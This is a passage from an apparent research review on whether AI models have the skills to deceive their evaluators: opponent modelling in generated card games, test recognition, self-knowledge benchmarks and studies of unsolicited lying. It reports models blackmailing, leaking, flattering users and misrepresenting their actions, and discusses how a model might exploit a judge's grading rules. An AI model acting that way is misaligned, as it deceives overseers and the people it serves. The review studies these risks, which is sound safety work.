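Independence would give 50%. The 2024 sycophancy result gives about 73%. The blackmail and leaking results give about 65% for the original models and 55% for the expanded set. A pessimist can reasonably cite the 73% figure, but it comes from old models and a test that partly measures skill.

This kind of bundling also seems easier to undo than the bundling of skills. o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The relationship between capability and safety also changes direction between developers. More capable models were safer among five from Anthropic (a correlation of 0.71) and eight from OpenAI (0.59), but less safe among five Qwen models (−0.90) and four from Mistral (−1.00). These groups are tiny, and if capability and safety were unrelated, four models would still fall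 into a perfect reverse order one time in 24. Still, the differences fit AISI's finding that a developer's effort matters more than a model's capability.

None of these tests fully establishes the fourth premise, because a model can flatter a user out of habit, without the objective that Shi and colleagues require for strategic deception. Estimating the chance that all four premises hold therefore requires evidence about the particular system's disposition, measured at its own level of capability.

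## Strategic skill in a tournament of generated games

Public leaderboards rarely test models against an opponent, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can use what it knows about its judge to plan. Competitive games provide better evidence, because each player has to plan ahead, hide some things and guess others while an opponent does the same.

Famous games like poker are a flawed test of strategic skill because models' training data contain plenty of advice on how to play them. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *GENSTRAT* by using a program that invents card games. They had 12 models play 50 of these games against each other.

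### Inventing a game

In every game, two players bet chips on hidden cards, and whatever one wins the other loses. The program chooses the deck, the phases of play and the scoring rules at random, then writes a matching rulebook. It simulates random play to reject bad games, such as those where one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals. Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed, and Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 that were as different as possible.

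One of the 50, number 4643, has a deck of eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each put 3 of their 10 chips in the pot and receive three cards. Players with certain hands can privately look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first betting round, a player can stake any number of chips. If nobody folds and both players still have more than 3 chips, there is a second round with one-chip bets. Before it starts, each player can peek at an opposing card, at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and then both draw another card. After the betting, if a player has a pair, both players simultaneously choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff", and if Alice has a king, both get the chance to swap cards. The higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3.

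Poker habits don't help much here. A king is worth 13 − 3 = 10 points, the same as a ten, so the queen is the best single card. Players who don't look ahead may be tempted to peek, but there is almost no reason to risk a chip on it. Once both players have drawn, they hold all eight cards between them, and each can work out the other's hand by elimination.

As with Epoch's computer-generated chess puzzles, no model can have memorised the solutions. Models can still apply general knowledge about bluffing or probability, and Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure this transfer. If the 50 games ever leak into training data, the program can produce more.

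They describe each game on five axes, using simulations with simple artificial players instead of language models:

- **State space** is the number of different situations that a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Temporal contingency** is how much the comparison between actions depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.
- **Opponent dependence** is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
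- **Information** is how much a player gains by taking their own cards into account when planning.
- **Precision** is the cost of choosing an action that is close to the best one.

Temporal contingency mattered most. Suppose a player can bet or check, and two futures are equally likely. If betting earns 4 chips in one future and 0 in the other, while checking earns 2 and −2, betting is better by 2 chips in both futures, and the game scores 0 on temporal contingency. Now suppose betting earns 3 or −1 and checking earns 1 either way. The four payoffs have a variance of 2. The game scores 0.5 because half of that variance arises from the better action changing with the future, while the other half arises from one future being better on average.

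The name is slightly misleading because the future includes cards the player hasn't seen. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a single guess at a hidden coin toss would get the maximum score of 1 without any planning.

### The ratings

Nine of the models played in April and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September and each played only three to five opponents. Each pair of models played each deal twice with the seats swapped, so neither model benefited from a better seat. There were 40,412 matches, each a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know which model they were facing.

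The rating system gives each model one number, α, for its strength. When model *i* plays model *j*, the expected difference between their winnings is

αᵢ − αⱼ

The ratings are the numbers that best fit all the results, with the average set to zero. A player who wins 3 chips finishes 6 ahead of the opponent, who has lost 3. The LMArena scores in the table come from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

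| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval | LMArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | 1474 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | 1475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | 1497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | 1487 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | 1472 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | 1502 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | – |
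| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 | 1452 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | 1417 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | 1433 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | 1441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | 1318 |

Newer and larger models generally have higher ratings, but this pattern doesn't hold within the top group. Fable 5.1 is level with the older Sonnet 4.6, and Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 could be noise. Llama accounts for more than half of the range. Without it, the ratings run from +0.50 to −0.79.

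### The same order in other games

A single rating per model describes the results well. The ratings predict that Astra will beat Llama by 3.28 chips per game, and the actual margin was 3.20. Of the 47 pairs of models that met, 41 had a margin in the predicted direction, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

The ranking also depends little on which games are used. When Shadarevian and colleagues removed any one game, models changed places only with others of similar strength. Ratings from 12 randomly chosen games typically had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. The scoring method matters more, and counting wins instead of chips lowers the correlation to 0.77.

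The best evidence for a general strategic skill comes from games outside the original 50. Shadarevian and colleagues fixed their predictions for ten new games from the same program before play, and the predicted and actual strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96. For ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ratings was 0.83. They then built six quite different games, including a board game, a market with two competing companies, and a contract negotiation. Correlations for individual games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and the average over all six correlated at 0.95.

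The market and the negotiation are not zero-sum, so the skill isn't limited to games where one side must lose. In the negotiation, a model's strength correlated more closely with its own earnings (0.82) than with the combined value of its deals to both sides (0.54).

### Strategy or general capability?

The strongest players could simply be the most capable models overall. To test this, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two things after the analyst removes what a third can predict about each. LMArena scores correlate at 0.72 with both the original ratings and the average over the six new games. The partial correlation between the ratings and the new games is therefore

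(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.90

The 95% interval is wide, at 0.34 to 1.00, but the tournament clearly predicts strength in new games better than LMArena does.

This doesn't establish that strategic skill is separate from general capability, because LMArena is a rather poor measure of general capability. It ranks Fable 5.1 first and Astra fifth, whereas Astra is ahead of Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index and in the tournament. A single general factor with loadings of 0.975 on each set of games and 0.74 on LMArena would reproduce all three correlations, and therefore the partial correlation of 0.90, without any separate strategic skill.

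A better test would control for an index built from many benchmarks. *AI GameStore* (2026), which tested models on games made for people, found a rank correlation of 0.94 between its overall ranking and such an index from Artificial Analysis. That comparison covers only seven models, but it suggests that a good measure of general capability might leave much less for a separate strategic skill to explain.

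Another test for separate skills is how much a model's strength varies from game to game. Shadarevian and colleagues divided the variance in strength into a main effect (differences between models' averages) and an interaction (how much better or worse each model does in particular games than its average implies). After they subtracted sampling noise, the interaction was 0.34 times the main effect, so average strength accounts for 1 / 1.34, or 75%, of the combined variance. Without Llama, the ratio rises to 0.65 and average strength's share falls to 61%, although the interval for that ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.31.

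Some of the interaction can arise without models having different skills. If one model beats another by 1 chip in an easy game and by 3 in a hard one, the difference counts as interaction, even though the same model is better at both. This happened often in the tournament. The gap between the top six models and the bottom three was 1.89 chips wider in the third of games with the most temporal contingency than in the third with the least.

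Shadarevian and colleagues subtracted each model's average strength before running their factor analysis, which removed the general factor that the leaderboard studies measured. Their first factor explained 38% of the remaining variance, which includes noise, so the gap between this figure and the 58–85% in the leaderboard studies is not strong evidence that skills are separate. In games that score high on this factor, strong models do even better and weak models even worse, so it mostly describes how far a game stretches the existing gaps between models.

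The models still differ in which games they play best. Fable 5.1 came first of ten in the new board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games. Gemma 4 does relatively better in games where private information matters more.

*Local jaggedness* measures a less predictable kind of unevenness. Shadarevian and colleagues used the five axes to predict a model's strength in each game from its results in the other 49. The predictions form a smooth surface, on which games with similar properties have similar values. Jaggedness is the typical size of the prediction errors after the removal of sampling noise:

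J = √(variance of the errors − average sampling variance)

Jaggedness is measured in standard deviations of a game's payoff under random play. If a model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.20 and sampling noise had a standard deviation of 0.16, its jaggedness would be √(0.20² − 0.16²) = 0.12. Llama has the highest value, 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 0.17. The other ten models range from 0 to 0.12, with Astra at 0.11 and Fable 5.1 at 0.00, but the method can't reliably separate models less than about 0.1 apart. Stronger models' results thus seem no harder to predict from game to game than weaker models' results, at least within this family of games.

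### Reading the opponent

A player can do well in these games without modelling the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games, and the frontier models broke even against equilibrium play in them. In the solved games where the researchers scored individual decisions, 99% of Astra's decisions were optimal against an equilibrium opponent.

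But equilibrium play doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In one three-card game, the equilibrium strategy often bluffs with a jack. Astra did this against Llama, which always called, and lost six chips each time. Astra had no memory of earlier deals, so it couldn't learn to stop. Its strength in that game was −0.95, despite its overall lead.

To exploit an opponent, a player must work out the opponent's strategy and then find the best response. Shadarevian and colleagues tested these steps separately. Three models wrote programs that could play 20 of the games, and other models then played against the programs with or without a full description of the program's strategy. On five solved games, the worst possible response to the program scores 0 and the best scores 1, though sampling error can push a score above 1.

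| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two stronger models exploited a known strategy almost perfectly, but they missed a substantial part of the possible gain when they had to infer the strategy.

When another model rated the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves, reasoning about the opponent wasn't associated with higher winnings either, even in games with high opponent dependence. Planning ahead was associated with higher winnings in games with high temporal contingency, and so was reasoning about one's own cards in games with high information scores. These are only correlations, but it makes sense that reasoning about the opponent didn't seem to help, because one short deal reveals very little about an opponent.

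Repeated play gives models more information about their opponents. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Claude Sonnet played 100 hands of poker per session. Agents that could keep notes between hands described their opponents' habits and based bluffs on them in 12–18% of hands, while agents without notes never did. Some of that difference may come from the method, since the raters judged opponent modelling from notes, which only one group could write. The labels in those notes pointed in the right direction 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

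Memory of past play may not be enough for a model to infer what its opponent expects. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. Given only the history of play, GPT-5.4 estimated the opponent's expectations less accurately than a constant guess of 50% would have. When the researchers replaced its estimates with the correct beliefs, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. Larger models and longer reasoning did not steadily improve play against the most sophisticated program in the main comparison.

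These results suggest that the second premise, modelling what the judge sees and believes, depends heavily on the information the model has. A model that finds the grading rules in its instructions or in a file may need very little skill at inference to exploit them. If it has to deduce the rules, a single test gives it little evidence, but training can provide feedback on thousands of attempts. A developer can therefore make exploitation harder, even for a model that plans extremely well, by hiding the judge's criteria.

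### From card games to evaluators

Planning against an evaluator is like playing these card games in that a system chooses actions whose value depends on later events and on what another party doesn't know, and it can gain by creating a false impression. The tournament is therefore some evidence for the third premise, the ability to plan, and it shows that this ability extends to unfamiliar rules.

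But the card games leave out much of the problem. A player learns from the rules that there is an opponent and which actions are available, whereas a system facing an evaluator may have to discover both. The system may also have to keep some trust that the evaluator has extended, which isn't a concern with a card opponent who expects bluffs. Bluffing is also a legal move in these games, so a model that bluffs is playing as instructed, and its bluffs are not evidence for or against the disposition premise.

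The board game Diplomacy involves trust, because seven players negotiate alliances and can break their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, and scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. With 12 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Duffy and colleagues measured broken promises in only four models, which broke between 35% and 51% of their promises, with no clear relationship to size.

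Taylor and Bergen (2025) studied deception more directly, using much simpler games, in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* They had 18 models choose between two actions, A and B, and send the other player a message. They did not tell the models to lie. A model misrepresented its action if, for example, it chose A and wrote that it had chosen B.

In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a player could gain by deceiving the other. Taylor and Bergen compared it with three situations that gave players less reason to lie: a cooperative game, a game with no rewards, and a version in which the other player had already chosen. For each model, they calculated how much more often it misrepresented its action in the main game than in these situations. They then correlated these differences with scores on two reasoning tests, one about causes and the other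 about who in a group is telling the truth.

| Main game compared with | Causal reasoning | Truth-teller puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative game | Not significant | 0.55 |
| Game with no rewards | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Other player has already chosen | 0.59 | Not significant |

All six correlations were positive. Models that reasoned better tended to lie more selectively, when a lie could help them. The evidence is modest, because only 17 models had reasoning scores and none of the four significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, as misrepresentation varied irregularly across sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

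Like sycophancy, this behaviour combines a skill with a disposition. The disposition was sometimes easy to change. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misrepresentation in eight of the 18 models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying completely, while Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often.

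## Social and self-awareness tested on the same 18 models

The card games tested how well models plan against an opponent but did not test self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on both social and self-related skills. Three of its tests come close to the capability premises. In these tests, the models had to judge whether a text came from an evaluation, work out what other people believed, and plan a series of actions.

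Li and colleagues define awareness as the ability to represent and use information about something, and they state that current models are not conscious. They conclude that awareness is "a distinct capability", so progress in reasoning need not bring progress in awareness. If they are right, a high score on the general capability factor is only weak evidence that a model can detect when it is being evaluated.

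### Fifteen tests in four groups

The benchmark has 14,381 items, which cover 15 functions.

| Group | Function | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Self-monitoring | Solves a problem padded with irrelevant facts, then lists the facts it used |
| | Calibration | Answers an expert-level question and states its confidence |
| | Self-report | Rates 18 statements about its own thinking from 1 to 5 |
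| Self-awareness | Knowledge boundary | Says whether it can answer a question |
| | Minimal self | Answers questions such as whether it needs three meals a day |
| | Self-recognition | Tells its own writing from a person's |
| | Self-image | Names its favourite ice cream flavour ten times |
| Social awareness | Theory of mind | Works out what one character thinks another believes |
| | Pragmatic reasoning | Finds the implied meaning of a remark |
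| | Cultural norms | Judges whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country |
| | Social cues | Infers feelings and motives from a short story |
| Situational awareness | Causal inference | Picks out the effect of an event in a news-like passage |
| | Misuse | Chooses a suitable response to a harmful request |
| | Planning | Chooses the valid plan for rearranging stacked blocks |
| | Stage judgement | Says whether a text comes from training, testing or deployment |

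Each function has a score out of 100. The overall score is the average of the four groups.

The theory-of-mind questions can be intricate. In one, the model has to say where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks a turnip is. But success on such puzzles may not carry over to real interactions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes experiments in which many openly available models failed after trivial changes to the task.

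To test self-recognition, the researchers have the model continue a short passage, then pair its continuation with the human original and label the two authors Entity 1 and Entity 2. The model must identify which entity it is in some questions, and which entity wrote each of two new texts in others. A model could answer the second kind by matching styles, without recognizing itself as either author.

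Stage judgement is the task closest to the first premise. The model sees a text, such as a request to list keywords for a research abstract, and must decide whether it comes from pre-training, fine-tuning, an evaluation or ordinary use.

### Self-knowledge mixed with knowledge

The calibration and knowledge-boundary tests share 453 difficult questions, 198 from GPQA Diamond and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam. To measure calibration, Li and colleagues sort a model's answers into ten bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The score is 100 minus the average gap. Unlike the Brier score, this doesn't directly reward accuracy, but an overconfident model still scores higher if it answers more questions correctly. A model that always reports 90% confidence scores 70 if it gets 60% of the answers right and 40 if it gets 30% right.

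The knowledge-boundary test has a bigger problem. The model answers a question, and in a separate conversation it says "yes" or "no" when asked whether it can answer that question. It earns credit for saying yes to a question it got right or no to one it got wrong. Here are three invented models that give the same reply every time and so have no self-knowledge at all:

| Right answers | Reply to "can you answer this?" | Knowledge-boundary score |
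|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always yes | 60 |
| 20% | Always yes | 20 |
| 20% | Always no | 80 |

Among models that always say yes, the test measures only accuracy on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. A weak model that always says no would score higher than all 18 tested models, whose scores range from 23.6 to 65.9.

Li and colleagues give 20.2 as the score for random guessing, but under their formula a model that picked yes or no at random would average 50, however many questions it got right. Thirteen of the 18 models scored below 50, which means they misjudged their own ability more often than not, presumably because they claimed they could answer questions that were too hard for them.

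*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. Psychologists also divide sensitivity by skill at the task, so that people don't seem to know themselves better just because they know more about the subject. Neither of the two tests in AwarenessBench makes this adjustment.

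### The scores

Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more advanced models generally did better.

Thirty-six people (engineers, PhD students and high-school students) took a shorter version with 153 questions. The median model beat the highest-scoring human group by 26.9% on social awareness and 8.7% on situational awareness. But even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and 50.6% on self-awareness.

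The last figure probably exaggerates the human lead. Li and colleagues gave all the human groups 100 on self-recognition without testing them, because three people in a pilot had got every question right. They also report that the median model beat people on only one of the 13 functions in the human comparison, stage judgement. That is hard to reconcile with its 26.9% lead on social awareness, since it could hardly have led by that much without beating people on at least one social function.

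### Is awareness a distinct capability?

Li and colleagues' main evidence is that models with similar general ability can have very different awareness scores. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have almost the same Chatbot Arena rating, yet the reported gap between their awareness scores is 24.2 points. That can't be right if the overall scores run from 45.8 to 66.1, because R1 scored 64.2 and so can be at most 18.4 points from any other model. The gap is 17.0 points on the 11 functions that also appear in the human test.

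A gap of 17 or 18 points is still large, but one pair of models says little about the correlation across all 18, which the paper doesn't report for either Arena ratings or GPQA. The overall awareness scores have a standard deviation of 6.5. If they correlated with Arena ratings at 0.7, the difference between two models with the same rating would have a standard deviation of

6.5 × √(1 − 0.7²) × √2 = 6.6 points

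The gap between R1 and Qwen would then be nearly three standard deviations, which is unusual, but some of that is expected because they are the pair with the largest gap. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would be 4.0 and such a gap would be close to impossible. The pair is therefore evidence against a very strong correlation, but it doesn't show whether the correlation is moderately strong or weak.

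The paper's appendix has better evidence, because it gives every model's group scores on the 11 functions. The self-awareness score there consists only of the knowledge-boundary test. The groups correlate as follows:

| | Knowledge boundary | Social awareness | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Knowledge boundary | – | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Social awareness | – | – | 0.61 |

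Scores on the four tests form a positive manifold. The first principal component explains 59% of the variance, and its eigenvalue of 2.35 is a little above the limit of about 2.17 for unrelated scores from 18 models on four tests. The loadings are 0.91 for social awareness, 0.82 for the knowledge boundary, 0.79 for situational awareness and 0.47 for metacognition. So most of the abilities the benchmark measures rise together, with metacognition as the exception.

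This shared factor could still be separate from general capability. One check is to compare models that reason at length before answering with similar models that don't, since such reasoning improves scores on most difficult benchmarks. On the same 11 functions, the reasoning models had much higher awareness scores in two of three comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.2 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.3, while GPT-5 Thinking scored 59.6 and GPT-5 Chat scored 46.0. In the third comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same with its reasoning turned on (50.1) as with it off (50.9).

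Some of this connection comes from the choice of tests, since rearranging blocks and working out causes are reasoning tasks, and the knowledge-boundary test reuses GPQA. The claim that progress in reasoning "does not necessarily" improve awareness is therefore true but weak, and calling awareness a distinct capability goes well beyond the evidence.

The correlation of 0.61 between social and situational awareness is the figure most relevant to the first two premises. With 18 models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.84. The situational score covers planning and causal inference as well as stage judgement, so the correlation doesn't isolate the ability to recognise a test.

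### Scores that fall as awareness rises

Correlations between individual functions ranged from −0.70 to 0.91. With only 18 models, two unrelated functions would have a correlation above 0.47 or below −0.47 about one time in 20, so chance alone should produce about five such correlations among the 105 pairs that the 15 functions form. But self-monitoring, self-report and self-image each correlated negatively with most of the other functions. Self-monitoring and self-image also correlated negatively with the overall score, even though both count towards it.

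Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models develop unevenly. It may instead result from how the researchers scored the tests, since these three are the least like tests of skill.

- **Self-monitoring** counts only the problems that the model solved. A strong model's score therefore covers harder problems than a weak model's, which could produce a negative correlation even if the strong model monitors itself better.
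- **Self-report** is a questionnaire originally written for people, and a higher self-rating earns a higher score. A boastful model does well.
- **Self-image** measures how often a model repeats itself. For each answer, the researchers square its share of the ten replies and add up the squares. Ten replies of "vanilla" score 1, while seven of "vanilla" and three of "chocolate" score 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

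It isn't obvious that a chatbot should have a favourite ice cream flavour, or that a stable preference is a skill. The self-image score also depends on how much randomness the developer or researcher allows in the model's choice of words. Ye and colleagues distinguish cognitive tests from personality tests, and self-report and self-image belong with the personality tests. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that self-knowledge falls behind as models improve.

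### Newer models

All 18 models came out between March 2024 and August 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date. Newer models answer many more of the expert-level questions correctly, which would raise their knowledge-boundary scores even if their self-knowledge had not improved. But self-knowledge does seem to have improved somewhat. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, which tests whether models can use their own confidence instead of asking them to describe it, found increasingly strong evidence of this ability in models released since early 2024.

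Social skills have advanced too. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rank responses to 137 social situations from best to worst. The models agreed with the experts' ranking 75% of the time on average, compared with 70% for 14 people, but were consistently weak on communication. Five models are too few to show how social skill correlates with anything else.

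### Can noisy tests make a skill look separate?

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim about social intelligence in an earlier study, *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. They tested 13 models on SESI, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions drawn from requests for relationship advice on Reddit. In one question, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying for over a month and going through the writer's belongings. The right answer reflects the advice in the five most popular comments.

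Xu and colleagues found that SESI scores correlated less with academic benchmarks than those benchmarks did with each other, and inferred that social intelligence is distinct. But the difference is modest. Without competition mathematics, on which about half the models scored below 5%, the other eight academic benchmarks correlate at an average of 0.72 with each other and about 0.6 with SESI. A single general factor with loadings of 0.85 on the academic tests and 0.7 on SESI would reproduce both averages and account for about half of the variance in SESI.

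Noise could in principle explain the difference. A test's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't random error, and low reliability weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Two tests of exactly the same skill, each with a reliability of 0.7, would correlate at only 0.7. Short tests can be noisy. For example, models' scores on the 40 social questions in AwarenessBench's human subset correlated at only 0.67 with their scores on the full set of 673, even though Li and colleagues chose those 40 to preserve the differences between models.

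Noise alone would lower SESI's average correlation from 0.72 to 0.6 only if the test's reliability were about (0.6 / 0.72)², or 0.69. With 500 questions, its reliability should be much higher. A score near 45% has a random error of about 2.2 points, while the models' scores have a standard deviation of about 7.4, even without the original davinci model, which scored 0.4%. Noise therefore makes up about (2.2 / 7.4)², or 9%, of the variance in scores, so the reliability is about 0.91, which would lower the correlation only to 0.69.

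Random error from the limited number of questions therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the rest may not reflect social intelligence. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the right answers from the Reddit comments, as well as some of the wrong ones. It came first on the test, ahead of GPT-4, perhaps because it tended to choose answers in its own phrasing. Davinci scored 0.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have failed to give answers in the required form.

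SESI also seems to measure a model's manner, not just its skill. The most common mistake was what Xu and colleagues call superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance however badly someone had behaved. Mixtral 8x7B scored 46% normally and 56% when told that it had a disagreeable personality, though that instruction is very unlikely to have improved its understanding of people. With only 13 models, the correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9.

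### Social skill in games

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 social games against each other, with winners determined by the games' rules instead of an answer key. The models ranged from the very small Qwen3 1.7B to GPT-5 mini. Their overall game ratings had rank correlations of 0.79 with MMLU-Pro and, for two theory-of-mind benchmarks, 0.89 with ToMBench and 0.83 with FANToM.

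The agreement was just as strong in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where a few players conceal their side while the rest try to identify them. Ratings in these games correlated at 0.81 with MMLU-Pro and 0.90 with ToMBench. This supports the idea that general capability, understanding what others believe, and using that understanding against them rise together.

Ratings in economic games, by contrast, had correlations near zero with MMLU-Pro (−0.05), GPQA (0.05) and ToMBench (−0.09). He and colleagues checked whether noise could explain why these games ranked the models differently by comparing the disagreement with split-half reliability, which is how well two halves of the same data agree. They found that the disagreement was too large to be noise.

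The scoring may partly explain the low correlations, because the ratings count only which player finished ahead. In a bargaining game, GPT-5 mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. Accepting a small share can be better than risking no deal, but it guarantees the other player finishes ahead. The low correlations may therefore reflect the models' objectives more than their skill. They are also imprecise, because with only ten models, an observed correlation of −0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.6.

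Skill at deceiving others also did not always match skill at catching deceivers. In The Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage a team's missions, GPT-5 mini was the best of the ten models at keeping spies off missions but only average as a spy. Qwen2.5 3B was also average as a spy but the worst at playing against spies. A test of how well a model detects deception may therefore be a poor guide to how well it could deceive a judge, even though both skills require it to work out what other players know.

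## Modelling oneself and recognising a test

The self-knowledge scores in AwarenessBench partly measure subject knowledge and boastfulness. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) avoids both with a game that needs no expertise and gives no credit for self-description. To score points, a model has to act on what it knows and on what the other players know.

### A game about who knows what

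The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a story in which the players enter and leave a room and move objects between a bag, a box and a basket. Players outside the room know who comes and goes, but not what happens inside. At the end of the story, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask a player what a container holds, tell a player what it holds, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing.

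There are four tasks:

- **Own knowledge.** The model itself will have to answer. It should pass if it stayed in the room. If it left while others stayed, it should ask its teammate, because someone may have moved the object.
- **Teammate's knowledge.** B will have to answer. The model should pass if B stayed in the room, and tell B the answer if someone switched the object after B left.
- **True or false belief.** B has left the room in every story. The model should tell B the answer only if B's belief is now wrong. Sometimes a player moves the object and then puts it back, so that B is right after all.
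- **Teammate or opponent.** The model should help its teammate but not an opponent. Lying to an opponent also counts as correct.

A model that always chooses the same one of the two plausible actions scores 50%, so 50% is the chance level in every task.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, using 26 kinds of scenario with ten versions of each. He also recruited ten people through Slack channels about AI alignment, and they did well on all four tasks.

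### Without written reasoning

In one condition, the models had to reply with an action and nothing else. Ackerman reports that recent models then reached human level at modelling other players. On their own knowledge, none did notably better than chance, and the scores did not rise with overall ability or release date. These are some of the individual scores, in per cent:

| Model | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
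|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.0 | 38.3 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

In the first two columns, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always identified when its teammate was out of date but showed no sign of detecting when it was out of date itself. The overall pattern is less clear-cut than Ackerman's summary. He writes that models older than GPT-5 failed all four tasks, yet GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 90% on one of them. Opus 4.6 scored close to chance on two of the three tasks about other players.

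Ackerman also found that scores on own knowledge correlated with no other task, while the other three tasks generally correlated well with each other. He gives individual scores for 14 models, seven capable ones and the seven weakest still available, and these correlate as follows:

| | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
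| Teammate's knowledge | – | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| True or false belief | – | – | 0.69 |

Own knowledge again has the weakest correlations, though they aren't zero. Choosing models from the two ends of the range inflates every figure in the table, which may be why the first row is higher than Ackerman's description suggests.

Low correlations are weak evidence that self-modelling is an independent skill, because hardly any of the models had it. Five of the seven capable models scored exactly 50.0%, presumably by choosing to pass every time. Their tied scores can't correlate with anything, which is an extreme case of range restriction.

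### A lack of self-knowledge or a reasonable bet?

The scoring has a flaw that affects own knowledge in particular. Suppose the model has left the room, and let *p* be the probability that the object is still where the model last saw it. If the model asks a truthful teammate, it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. If it passes and gives its old answer, it earns *p* points on average. Passing is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half, yet the test counts it as a mistake. The two tasks about a teammate's beliefs don't have this problem, because telling B the answer turns a certain loss into a gain of half a point.

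Some models may well reason this way. In one transcript that Ackerman prints, DeepSeek-R1 compares the guaranteed half point from asking with the full point from passing, concludes that the object has probably not moved, and passes.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that this explains the whole failure. Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and left the points unchanged. For a model that had left the room, the list gave the container's contents at the time it left and included a reminder that things can happen while the model is outside. Six of the seven capable models then scored 100% on own knowledge, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60% to 43%. So most of the capable models can choose the right action once they are given the relevant fact, although the reminder may also have led them to treat a move as more likely.

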